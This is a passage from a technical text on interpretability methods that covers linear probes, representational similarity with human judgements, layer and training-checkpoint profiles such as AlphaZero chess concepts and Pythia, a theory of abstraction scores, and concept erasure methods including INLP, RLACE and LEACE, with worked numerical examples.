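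A probe may confuse classes within the same human group more often than classes from different groups. Its labels cannot explain this pattern, because they do not contain the hierarchy, but the input can, since classes in the same group, such as dogs and cats, may look alike. The agreement should therefore also be compared with the usual baselines, the raw pixels and an untrained network.

### Comparing similarities directly

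Representational similarity analysis compares a layer with human judgements without training a probe. The researcher shows the same pictures to people and to the network, and lists how similar each pair of pictures is according to each. On the human side the numbers may come from ratings, or from asking people to arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. On the network's side, the similarity of pictures i and j is usually the correlation between their activations,

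sᵢⱼ = (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)·(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) / (‖hᵢ − h̄ᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ − h̄ⱼ‖),

where h̄ᵢ is the average of the numbers in hᵢ, subtracted from each of them. The two lists have different scales, so the last step compares only their rankings. For m pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose people judge a lizard and a dog most similar, a lizard and a leaf next, and a dog and a leaf least. A layer that responds to colour puts the lizard and the leaf first and the lizard and the dog second. Two of the three pairs then differ by one rank, and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

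Distances in a hierarchy can replace human ratings. For example, Malashin and colleagues measured the distances between classes in a network's features, counted the links between the same classes in WordNet, and correlated the two sets of distances.

The value of ρ depends on everything that makes activations similar, so a concept that shifts them only slightly hardly affects it. A layer could encode plurals along a perfectly consistent direction and still have a low ρ if sentence length causes most of the variation. The choice of layer also matters. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the closest match with human behaviour in the final layer of convolutional networks, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on images with text.

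### Human and machine vision at three levels of abstraction

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether networks agree with people equally well on fine and coarse distinctions. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures. Some sets showed three different kinds of thing, some three examples of one kind, and some two of one kind and one of another. For each set, they took the two pictures whose activations had the largest dot product and counted the third as the network's choice.

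The table gives the percentage of sets on which a network and the majority of people chose the same picture. Random guessing would give 33%. ViT-B (medium) and ViT-L (large) are transformers trained to classify images, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Network | Three different kinds | Three of one kind | Two of one kind, one of another |
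|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| People | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

ViT-L separates classes better than any other network in the table, but the way it relates different classes to one another matches the human hierarchy at close to chance level. In ViT-B, lizards lay near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A probe could detect "lizard" in such a network with high accuracy without showing that the network organises the surrounding concepts differently from people.

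A network can score low even if it encodes the human organisation, because other variation may mask it. The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), reports representational similarity analysis before and after a linear transformation of the activations, fitted to human choices about a separate set of pictures. On one set of human arrangements, SigLIP's correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.74, while ViT-B's rose only from 0.06 to 0.23. A linear transformation could therefore recover much of the human structure from SigLIP, but less from ViT-B.

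The transformation also makes the comparison less strict. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision networks to human choices, then used each network to generate a set of artificial choices. They refitted all 20 networks to each set and checked whether the network that had generated it predicted it best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time. Fitting raises the scores but makes the networks harder to tell apart, so a study that uses it should also report the unfitted scores.

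Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a larger version of SigLIP to human choices, used it to judge ten million sets of pictures, and trained the other networks to reproduce its judgements. Agreement with people on sets showing three different kinds of thing rose to between 66% and 69% for every network. This is higher than the agreement among people because the networks' answers are compared with the majority choice, which is less variable than one person's. The lizards moved closer to other animals. Some of ViT-B's improvement did not depend on the human data. When it learned from the same SigLIP model without the human fitting, its score rose from 36% to 56%, about two thirds of the full gain. For DINOv2, the same control lowered the score from 57% to 49%, whereas the human-fitted model raised it to 69%.

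In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained networks were also better at learning a new class from a single example. This suggests that a more human-like organisation can help performance, but it does not show which concepts the networks use.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open language models with people on 128 everyday objects. Models trained to follow instructions agreed with people more closely than models without this training. Studdiford and colleagues used the models' answers because there is no general way to decide which activations to compare across different families of models. The results therefore have the same limit as abstraction match on outputs.

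### Several meanings of "concept alignment"

So far, concept alignment has meant the degree to which a probe's direction captures the intended concept. Researchers also use the term for agreement between two systems, and Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show that this covers several different properties. They study sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe each activation with a few active entries from a long list of learned features. For network i, let Eᵢ be the encoder that converts an activation hᵢ into this description, and Dᵢ the decoder that converts it back. For two networks given the same input, Dhimoila and colleagues define

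translation: Dⱼ(Eᵢ(hᵢ)) = hⱼ,

concept consistency: Eᵢ(hᵢ) = Eⱼ(hⱼ).

Translation means that the first network's description is enough to reconstruct the second network's activation, while concept consistency requires the two descriptions to match entry by entry. Translation can work perfectly even when the descriptions disagree. For example, the first autoencoder might mark dogs with entry 1 and the second might mark them with entry 2, while the second decoder stores the dog direction under both entries.

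Either property can hold for each input or only for the collection as a whole. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, one system might use entry 1 for dogs while the other uses it for cats. Entry 1 is then active for half the pictures in both systems, so the overall statistics match, but the systems differ on every picture.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested these distinctions on activations from three vision models. Training for translation gave a translation score of 0.73 and a consistency score of 0.22, while training for consistency gave 0.14 for translation and 0.60 for consistency. When they trained only to match the overall statistics of the descriptions, consistency was 0. Training for all the properties together, with matched pairs for one input in a hundred, gave 0.73 for translation and 0.80 for consistency. When human judges matched features between models, the odds of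 a correct match were 1.5 times as high for features with high combined scores as for those with low ones. The scores are proxies, because there is no list of the models' true concepts to check them against.

The comparisons are between networks, but the same distinctions apply to comparisons with people. Representational similarity analysis uses the same inputs for both sides but compares only how each side relates those inputs to one another. Rotating all of a layer's activations together changes every concept direction but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. A high score therefore does not show that the layer has a direction for "animal" or what that direction is.

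### When the human hierarchy is itself doubtful

In one of Boggust and colleagues' examples, ResNet20 divided its probability for an image among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. If "shark" has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the match is 0.28 nats. With a hierarchy that grouped large ocean animals together, the same prediction would have a match of 0.95 nats. The biological difference depends on features such as gills, which are hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide, so the network may have learned a sensible visual grouping that the hierarchy does not contain.

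Whether this is a fault depends on the system's purpose. If the system has to identify mammals, it is a fault, and Boggust and colleagues suggest training on images that show the biological differences. If the system only has to sort pictures by appearance, they suggest changing the hierarchy. Other mismatches come from arbitrary groupings in the hierarchy. For example, CIFAR-100 divides vehicles into two groups only because every group has to contain five classes, so a network that ignores this division hasn't missed a concept that people would recognise.

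Researchers who keep revising a hierarchy can eventually make any network pass the test. It is fairer to choose the competing hierarchies in advance, such as one based on biology and one based on appearance, and then compare how well the network matches each on new images, using random groups of the same sizes as a baseline. Human similarity judgements can serve as a further check. If people also place sharks near whales, the network's grouping is closer to human judgement than the official hierarchy is.

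Those judgements also vary from person to person. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment, one person agreed with the majority on only 62% of the sets that showed three different kinds of thing. Hierarchies also treat membership as all or nothing, whereas people consider some members more typical than others. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a wolf, which belongs to the same species as a schnauzer in their hierarchy but which most people consider a much less typical dog. A layer that places wolves at the edge of the dogs would score lower against the hierarchy, even though its arrangement is closer to how people think.

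## Following an abstraction through the layers and over training

All the scores so far can describe a single layer of a trained network. Repeating them at every layer and at every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) shows where in the network an abstraction becomes readable and when in training this happens. The resulting curves are easy to produce, but a rise or fall in them can have several causes.

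### Layer profiles

To make a layer profile, a researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the network, saves every layer's activations, trains a separate probe of the same kind on each layer, and plots the test scores against depth. Alain and Bengio made some of the first profiles in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because probing does not affect the network. Their labels were the classes the networks had learned to predict.

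In ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. Only one block raised the error, by one percentage point. Some of this improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs, because Alain and Bengio pooled each feature over all positions in the image, which left 256 numbers per image in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all gave the probes 1,024 numbers.

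The steady improvement also depends on the choice of labels. A classifier's last step is linear, so training pushes the final activations to make the output classes separable by a linear probe. This pressure does not apply to concepts that are not output classes, so they need not become more readable with depth. For example, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) summarises work finding that BERT's earlier layers encoded grammar, while later ones encoded which expressions refer to the same thing and what type of entity a name denotes.

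A profile can rise even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% with depth while all the weights were still random. Most of the improvement came from the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A trained network's profile is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained network's profile for comparison. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero network that plays the board game Hex, uses a different correction, the control-task gap at every layer.

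Profiles can also reveal layers that do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, a problem that the falling training loss had not revealed.

### Choosing the layer to probe

Each block in a transformer adds its output to the existing activation, so a concept that one block computes can remain readable in all the later ones. The layer with the highest probe accuracy may therefore come after the one that computes the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead looks for the "belief layer", where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most steeply, and requires the accuracy there to be within a few per cent of the best. For example, if the average score is 0.50, 0.55,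 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95 in five successive layers, the steepest rise is at the third layer, although the score is highest at the fifth. A steep rise suggests that the network is computing the concept there, but each layer has its own probe, and a more confident probe can produce the same rise.

Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, automatically select a layer for each concept based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They tested the method on several networks and datasets and report that the results support it. Choosing a layer requires some criterion for how information is arranged, because no layer can contain more information about the concept, in the ordinary sense, than the raw input. Regularity can favour a later layer that contains the same information in a simpler arrangement.

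The best layer to probe is often in the middle. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model is making something up, lists possible reasons. For example, middle layers may contain more varied information about meaning than the last layer, or they may have already compressed redundant details while keeping the structure that the probe needs. There may be no single best layer. In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, the blogger jamesrahenry reports that, in a comparison of 34 models, curves showing how well each layer separates a concept often had several peaks.

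Researchers can also choose a layer by the effect of editing its activations. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of a network that recognises individual animals, uses layer 9, where shifting activations along the concept direction gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to performance. The paper also shows that a profile depends on the probe. Two trained linear classifiers gave almost the same profile for an animal's sex, but the difference of class means did much worse. Its best AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.77.

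Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a case in which the choice of layer affected the direction more than they expected accuracy to reveal. For an activation h, let f_k(h) be the probability that the rest of ResNet50 assigns to class k, and let v be the direction of a dog probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed

S_k = ∇f_k(h)·v,

the rate at which this probability changes as h moves along v. They then recorded the share of dog images for which S_k was positive. More than a hundred of ResNet50's classes are dog breeds. In the layer they mainly used, a small step along v raised the probability of a dog class about 70% of the time. For most other classes the figure was close to 50%, as one would expect if the direction were irrelevant to them.

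Several late layers showed no clear increase for the dog classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think this happened because the probes there had poor concept alignment, meaning they relied on correlates of dogs, and not because dogs had become hard to separate. They base this partly on earlier findings that concepts become more readable with depth. This is plausible for dogs, since so many of the output classes are dogs, but it is still an inference. The score itself may also explain the result. If nearly all of a picture's probability is already on dog breeds, raising one breed's probability has to lower another's, so even a perfect dog direction could score near 50%. The result is still a good reason to check a direction's effect before treating an accurate probe's layer as the right one.

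### Retraining the probe or freezing it

A researcher can follow a concept over training by fitting a new probe at every checkpoint, which tests whether any direction encodes the concept at that point. Another option is to train one probe and apply it unchanged to all the checkpoints, to test whether one particular direction encodes the concept throughout.

Suppose a plural subject gives the activation (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0), with random variation of standard deviation 0.5 in each number. A probe that classifies by the sign of the first number makes about 2% errors. Further training then rotates all the activations by 60 degrees and the next layer's weights to match. The next layer computes the same scores, so the network's behaviour is unchanged, and a retrained probe still makes 2% errors. But the original probe, if left frozen, makes 16% errors, because cos 60° is 0.5 and the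 two classes are therefore half as far apart along its direction. Its error rate would be 50% after a rotation of 90 degrees and 84% after 120 degrees.

The fall in the frozen curve shows only that the concept's direction has moved relative to the probe. To find out whether the whole activation space has turned, we can take inputs that have nothing to do with the concept and fit the rotation R that minimises

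Σ ‖R hᵢ(early) − hᵢ(late)‖²,

where hᵢ(early) and hᵢ(late) are the activations for input i at the two checkpoints. If the late probe works on the rotated early activations, the space has turned as a whole. If it fails while a retrained probe succeeds, the concept has moved relative to other information. The map should be no more flexible than a rotation, since highly flexible maps can appear to find a match even in untrained networks. It also helps to centre the activations at each checkpoint first, as in tests across contexts.

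A frozen probe from the end of training shows when the final format appeared, and one from an early checkpoint shows how long the early format survived. One can also measure the angle between probes from different checkpoints. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues that tracked such angles over training for several language tasks. Two probes from the same checkpoint can also differ if they were trained on different examples, so the angle between them should serve as the baseline.

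The abstraction score avoids this problem, because a rotation leaves the angle between a concept's directions in two contexts unchanged.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known study to follow abstractions across both layers and training checkpoints is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues. The network they studied has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, or 256 for every square of the board. It trained for a million steps without seeing any human games.

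McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with hand-written scores for features such as king safety. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, computed every concept's value in each position, and trained new probes for each block at many checkpoints. The probes for numerical concepts had 100,000 training positions, with another 30,000 each for validation and testing. The same human positions were used throughout. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so testing on them would have mixed changes in the network with changes in the positions.

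For a numerical concept with true values c, predictions ĉ and average value c̄, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)².

For a yes-or-no concept, the score was the accuracy corrected for chance. Plotting one concept's scores over all blocks and checkpoints gives a surface that McGrath and colleagues call a what-when-where plot, which shows what the network encodes, when in training, and at what depth. Besides the raw-board probes described earlier, they trained control probes on random target numbers.

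Many concepts started to become more readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hardly readable until 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks, and the curve levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar plots, so the order of events was not specific to one run.

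Concepts differed in their profiles over depth. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate became more readable throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead before any explicit search. Other scores, including those for threats and for the difference in material, peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply in well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use this information and then discard it or re-encode it non-linearly. Probing only the last layer would have missed it. Because these scores fall in later blocks, the rising profiles of output classes are a poor guide to other concepts.

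The architecture can also shape a profile. Each convolution in AlphaZero combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's attack across the board. Close-range captures can therefore become readable before long-range ones, in which case the average score rises gradually even if each capture becomes readable quite suddenly.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of these the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation does not need to anticipate the outcome, but AlphaZero's network benefits from anticipating it. The probe may therefore have been accurate about AlphaZero's internal evaluation and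 wrong only about Stockfish's.

McGrath and colleagues caution that no threshold for r² establishes that a network represents a concept, though they consider a sharp rise stronger evidence than a high value alone. A low score for threats could mean that the network doesn't compute them, or that it assigns them different values than Stockfish does. The probes also had to leave out most of the activations, so if the network marks a capturable queen on the square where it stands, a probe may read only the squares where queens are most often at risk.

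The probes could also have detected something that merely accompanies a concept, and changing the board does not always separate the two. If moving a queen would expose its own king, for example, changing what the queen may capture also changes other facts about the position. Editing the activations would be more direct, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it could produce activations unlike any the network normally processes.

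A further analysis predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the concept values. Early in training the estimate depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important predictors only later. This connects the concepts to the output only through correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the network uses them than an edit would be.

### A theory of the abstraction score during training

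A probe's accuracy can stay high while the arrangement of the concept changes. Yang and colleagues derived how the abstraction score should change as a network learns. They start from a linear network with one hidden layer that learns about red and blue squares and circles.

The average input for each class is the sum of four parts. One is the same for all classes. The shape part has opposite signs for squares and circles, and the colour part has opposite signs for red and blue. The interaction part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the other for the remaining two classes. The same division applies to the hidden activations and to the targets, the outputs that the network should learn to produce. For any of them,

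ν = (squared size of the interaction part) / (squared size of the shape part).

For activations, this is the same ν as in the earlier formula for the abstraction score. If νx is the value for the inputs and νy the value for the targets, the score at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy)).

Suppose each input is the list (s, c, 0.71sc), where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The third number is the interaction, so νx is 0.71², or 0.5, and the inputs have an abstraction score of 0.33. If the targets are (s, c, 0.14sc), νy is 0.02 and their score is 0.96. Then √(0.5 × 0.02) is 0.1, so the hidden layer's score ends at 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the network only had to output s and c, νy would be 0 and the final score would be 1, whatever the inputs.

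The square root comes from the way each part grows. Let λ be the squared size of a part in the hidden activations, a and b its squared sizes in the inputs and targets, and γ a constant that is larger when the training penalty on the output weights is weaker. Then

rate of change of λ = 2γλab / (1 + γλ)².

When λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and λ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ab. When λ is large, the denominator is close to γ²λ² and λ² grows at a constant rate of 4ab/γ. The ratio of λ² for the interaction part to λ² for the shape part therefore approaches νxνy, so ν, the ratio of the λs themselves, approaches √(νxνy).

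This also explains why the score can rise above its final value. In the example, the exponential rate for shape is 100 times the rate for the interaction. Suppose both parts start at the same very small size. By the time the shape part has grown a thousandfold, the interaction part has grown by only 7%, and the score is about 0.998. Later the shape part grows more slowly while the interaction part keeps growing, and the score falls towards 0.82. The network is still learning during this fall, because the targets contain an interaction that it has to reproduce, so a falling abstraction score is not necessarily a sign of forgetting.

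The smaller the starting weights, the closer the score's peak comes to 1 and the longer the score stays there, though the extra time grows only logarithmically. With very large starting weights, both parts begin in the slow phase, and the score hardly exceeds its final value. Yang and colleagues prove this for cases where νxνy is below 1 and the score starts below its final value. In practice, training may stop before the decline begins, so a score near 1 might still fall with more training.

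### Depth and non-linear functions

With L hidden layers, the targets have more influence on the last one. Rewriting the theory's result in terms of ν gives, for the last hidden layer at the end of training,

ν_last = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1)).

For the same inputs and targets, the final score rises from 0.82 with one hidden layer to 0.93 with four and 0.95 with nine, approaching the targets' score of 0.96. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, extra depth would lower the score. The theory also predicts that, with four hidden layers, the scores would be 0.33 for the inputs and 0.58, 0.76, 0.86 and 0.93 for the successive layers.

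Non-linear functions can undo some of this. Let one neuron receive s + c and another s − c, and then replace negative numbers with zero, as the common function ReLU does:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shape direction, red | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Shape direction, blue | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
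| Abstraction score | 1 | 0 |

The example is extreme because it has only two neurons. For very wide layers, Yang and colleagues prove that both ReLU-type functions and the error function, an S-shaped curve, multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1. The same layer can therefore have a higher score when its activation is measured before the non-linear function than after it.

The choice of activation function also affects training. With the error function, the simple end-point law still predicts the outcome well. With ReLU, the outcome depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Under additional symmetry assumptions, even when the targets contain no interaction, a ReLU network reaches a score of 1 only if νx is at most 1. For much larger νx, the score approaches −1, whereas the linear theory predicts 1.

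Yang and colleagues tested the training predictions on small image networks that learned shape and colour from computer-generated scenes. Over 20 repetitions, larger starting weights lowered the peak score, and adding layers raised the final score. In an eight-layer network, deeper layers also scored higher. The agreement is encouraging because these networks broke many of the theory's assumptions, but it covers only the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

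For two large models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 E2B for text, they tested only the effect of non-linear functions. In the feedforward step just before the measured activations, they replaced the non-linear function, a smooth variant of ReLU, with one that leaves numbers unchanged. In DINOv3, the abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, they examined 18 bilingual concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The score rose for all 18, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. These tests used models that were already trained, so they do not confirm the predicted course of training.

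The exact solutions rest on strong assumptions: the output weights always have their best possible values for the current hidden layer, there are only two concepts with two values each, all four classes are equally common, and the four parts are perpendicular to one another. The formula for depth also assumes that all layers grow at the same rate, and the theory of non-linear functions covers only one hidden layer of unlimited width. These results therefore can't be used to predict what score "plural subject" will reach in a language model. They are more useful as a warning that a score can peak early and then decline.

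### Concepts across language-model checkpoints

A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts the next token overall, but doesn't show which concepts it is learning. Wang and colleagues tried to separate concept learning from overall prediction in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, open models with published checkpoints. They used 19 checkpoints between steps 1 and 143,000, and 12 properties, including part of speech, grammatical relations and types of named entity.

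Their measure, Concept Energy, tests whether the prediction loss is especially sensitive to the directions that carry a concept:

1. Train a new linear probe for the concept at each layer and checkpoint, and take the k directions it uses out of the d dimensions of the activation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which shows how small changes in each number would affect the loss.
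3. Find π, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the k directions, over many tokens.
4. Compare π with k/d, the share expected for random directions, by computing log₂(π / (k/d)).
5. Do the same for a probe trained on random labels, and subtract its result.

Suppose the activations have 2,000 dimensions and the probe uses one direction, so the expected share is 0.0005. If the real probe's direction captures a share of 0.004, which is 8 times the expected share, the probe scores 3. If the control probe's direction captures 0.001, which is twice the expected share, that probe scores 1. The Concept Energy is then 3 − 1 = 2.

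Wang and colleagues compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the control-task gap rose fastest. The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. This fits their hypothesis that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read out. But using the first peak biases the energy timing early. The energy came first for only 8 and 7 properties, respectively, when they used the highest peak, and for 4 in each model when they used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated. The difference in the shapes of the two curves is clearer. The probes' scores usually rose and then levelled off, while about 45% of the energy curves had more than one peak.

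They also studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, using sentences with one to four attractors, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". The probe for the verb's number improved fastest at around step 300, well before the model's preference for grammatical sentences, which improved fastest at around step 1,400 on a separate set of tests. However, a baseline given only the last token before the verb was 84.7% accurate, probably because an attractor there has the opposite number to the subject and so reveals it. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, so only the eight or so points above the baseline are good evidence of anything more abstract.

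Probes can also still read a concept from the activations after its influence on the output has declined. Early in training, both models' predictions came to resemble plain word frequencies, most closely at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B. The predictions then moved away from word frequencies, but probes could still read a word's frequency from the activations about as well as before.

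Wang and colleagues stress that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept. Concept Energy depends on directions found by probes, which may include correlates of the concept, and the study covers only two sizes of one model family. They also point out that researchers have not independently confirmed the common assumption that changes in a probe's score directly track what a model is learning.

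Other researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Bayazit and colleagues trained a single sparse dictionary of features across several checkpoints and followed how the features emerged and settled. This method can reveal features that nobody thought to label, but someone still has to match them to human abstractions afterwards.

### Which curves to plot together

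For an abstraction such as "the subject is plural", the following set of curves distinguishes most of these cases:

1. Fix one set of test inputs for all layers and checkpoints. Include contexts that the probes have not seen and cases where the usual correlates are misleading, such as a singular noun next to the verb.
2. Train a new probe at every layer and checkpoint, and plot its control-task gap. Add the scores for the raw input and for the network before its first training step.
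3. Apply the final checkpoint's probe to the earlier ones, both directly and after fitting a rotation.
4. Plot the abstraction score, with the score for shuffled labels as a baseline.
5. Plot the network's performance on examples that require the abstraction, and not only its overall loss.

The axis for training steps should be logarithmic, because in the Pythia models many of the changes happened before step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If the network is small enough, repeating the training with different starting weights is also worthwhile. The curves will often differ, and how they differ suggests what to test next.

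| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's score is high from the start | The input or random mixing makes the concept readable | Measure what training adds to the baselines |
| The retrained probe succeeds but the frozen one fails | The concept's direction has moved | Fit a rotation on unrelated inputs |
| Probe accuracy stays high while the abstraction score falls | The direction has become more dependent on context | Train the probe in one context and test it in another |
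| The probe's score falls in late layers while the task score stays high | Later layers have discarded the concept or re-encoded it | Try a flexible probe there, and edit an earlier layer |
| The probe's score rises long before the task score | The network does not yet use the information, or the probe reads a correlate | Test misleading cases, then edit the activations |
| The task score rises but no probe improves | The concept is in another format or at another token, or the task doesn't need it | Probe other tokens, and check the task for shortcuts |

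For agreement in Pythia-410M, the fifth pattern would make two checkpoints especially useful to edit, one near step 300, when the probe is improving fastest, and one after step 1,400. If removing the subject's number changed the verb only at the later checkpoint, the network probably learned to use the information after it became readable. If the edit had an equally strong effect at both checkpoints, the delay would more likely come from how the task measures agreement.

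## Removing an abstraction and measuring the loss in performance

Deleting the subject's number at two checkpoints would be an example of erasure, an edit that removes the information about a concept from the activations. If a network uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", erasing it should make the network worse at that choice. But almost any edit does some damage, so researchers compare the loss with the loss from removing something else of the same size:

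effect = task score after removing something else − task score after removing the concept.

If a model chooses the right verb form 95% of the time after a random edit to its hidden layers, and 70% of the time after an edit that removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the effect of removing that information is 25 percentage points. How well this figure measures the model's reliance on the information depends on how precisely the edit removes it.

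### Removing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, uses probes to find what to remove:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and take its weights w.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h / w·w) w, so that this probe's score is the same for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

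One round of removal is rarely enough to eliminate an abstraction. In the earlier six-sentence example, the best classifier had the weights (1, −1), even though plurality moves the activation along (1, 0). The table shows what remains after three different edits.

| Subject | Length | Activation | One round of INLP | Difference of means removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | short | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
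| plural | medium | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| plural | long | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| singular | short | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| singular | medium | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| singular | long | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

After one round of INLP, a new probe can still label four of the six sentences correctly. A second round removes the only remaining direction and turns every activation into (0, 0), which also destroys the information about length. Mean projection, which instead removes the direction between the two class means, makes the activations of plural and singular sentences identical in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection on stored word vectors hid gender from linear probes about as well as many rounds of INLP, and disturbed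 the other relations between words less.

RLACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for the best directions to remove by treating erasure as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yᵢ, θ·Phᵢ).

Here θ is a linear probe trained to predict the labels yᵢ, and P is a projection that removes at most k directions to prevent this. The set of such projections is hard to search, so RLACE temporarily allows P to remove directions partially, and improves θ and P in alternating small steps.

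The test used BERT's activations for short biographies. A linear probe identified the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. After RLACE removed a single direction, the probe's accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to get a similar result on gender, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%. The profession classifier was retrained after each edit, so these figures measure what information survived, not what the original classifier had used.

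### LEACE and why equal class means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula. Let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_hz the matrix of covariances between the activations and the labels. Let W = Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The edited activation is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ),

where P is the projection onto the directions spanned by WΣ_hz. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.) The formula centres and rescales the activation, isolates the part that varies with the labels, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result.

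For a concept with two values, this simplifies. With δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and w = Σ⁻¹δ,

r(h) = h − [ w·(h − μ) / w·δ ] δ.

The edit uses the weights w to measure how strongly the activation expresses the concept, as a classifier would, and then moves the activation along the difference of means. In the six-sentence example, w points along (1, −1) and δ is (2, 0), so LEACE subtracts exactly what the subject contributed and leaves the effect of length in both numbers. The average squared change is 1, compared with 3.7 for mean projection. In general, no linear map with an offset can make the class means equal with a smaller average squared change.

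Equal means defeat every linear probe because a linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation:

average of (v·h + b) over plural sentences = v·μ₊ + b.

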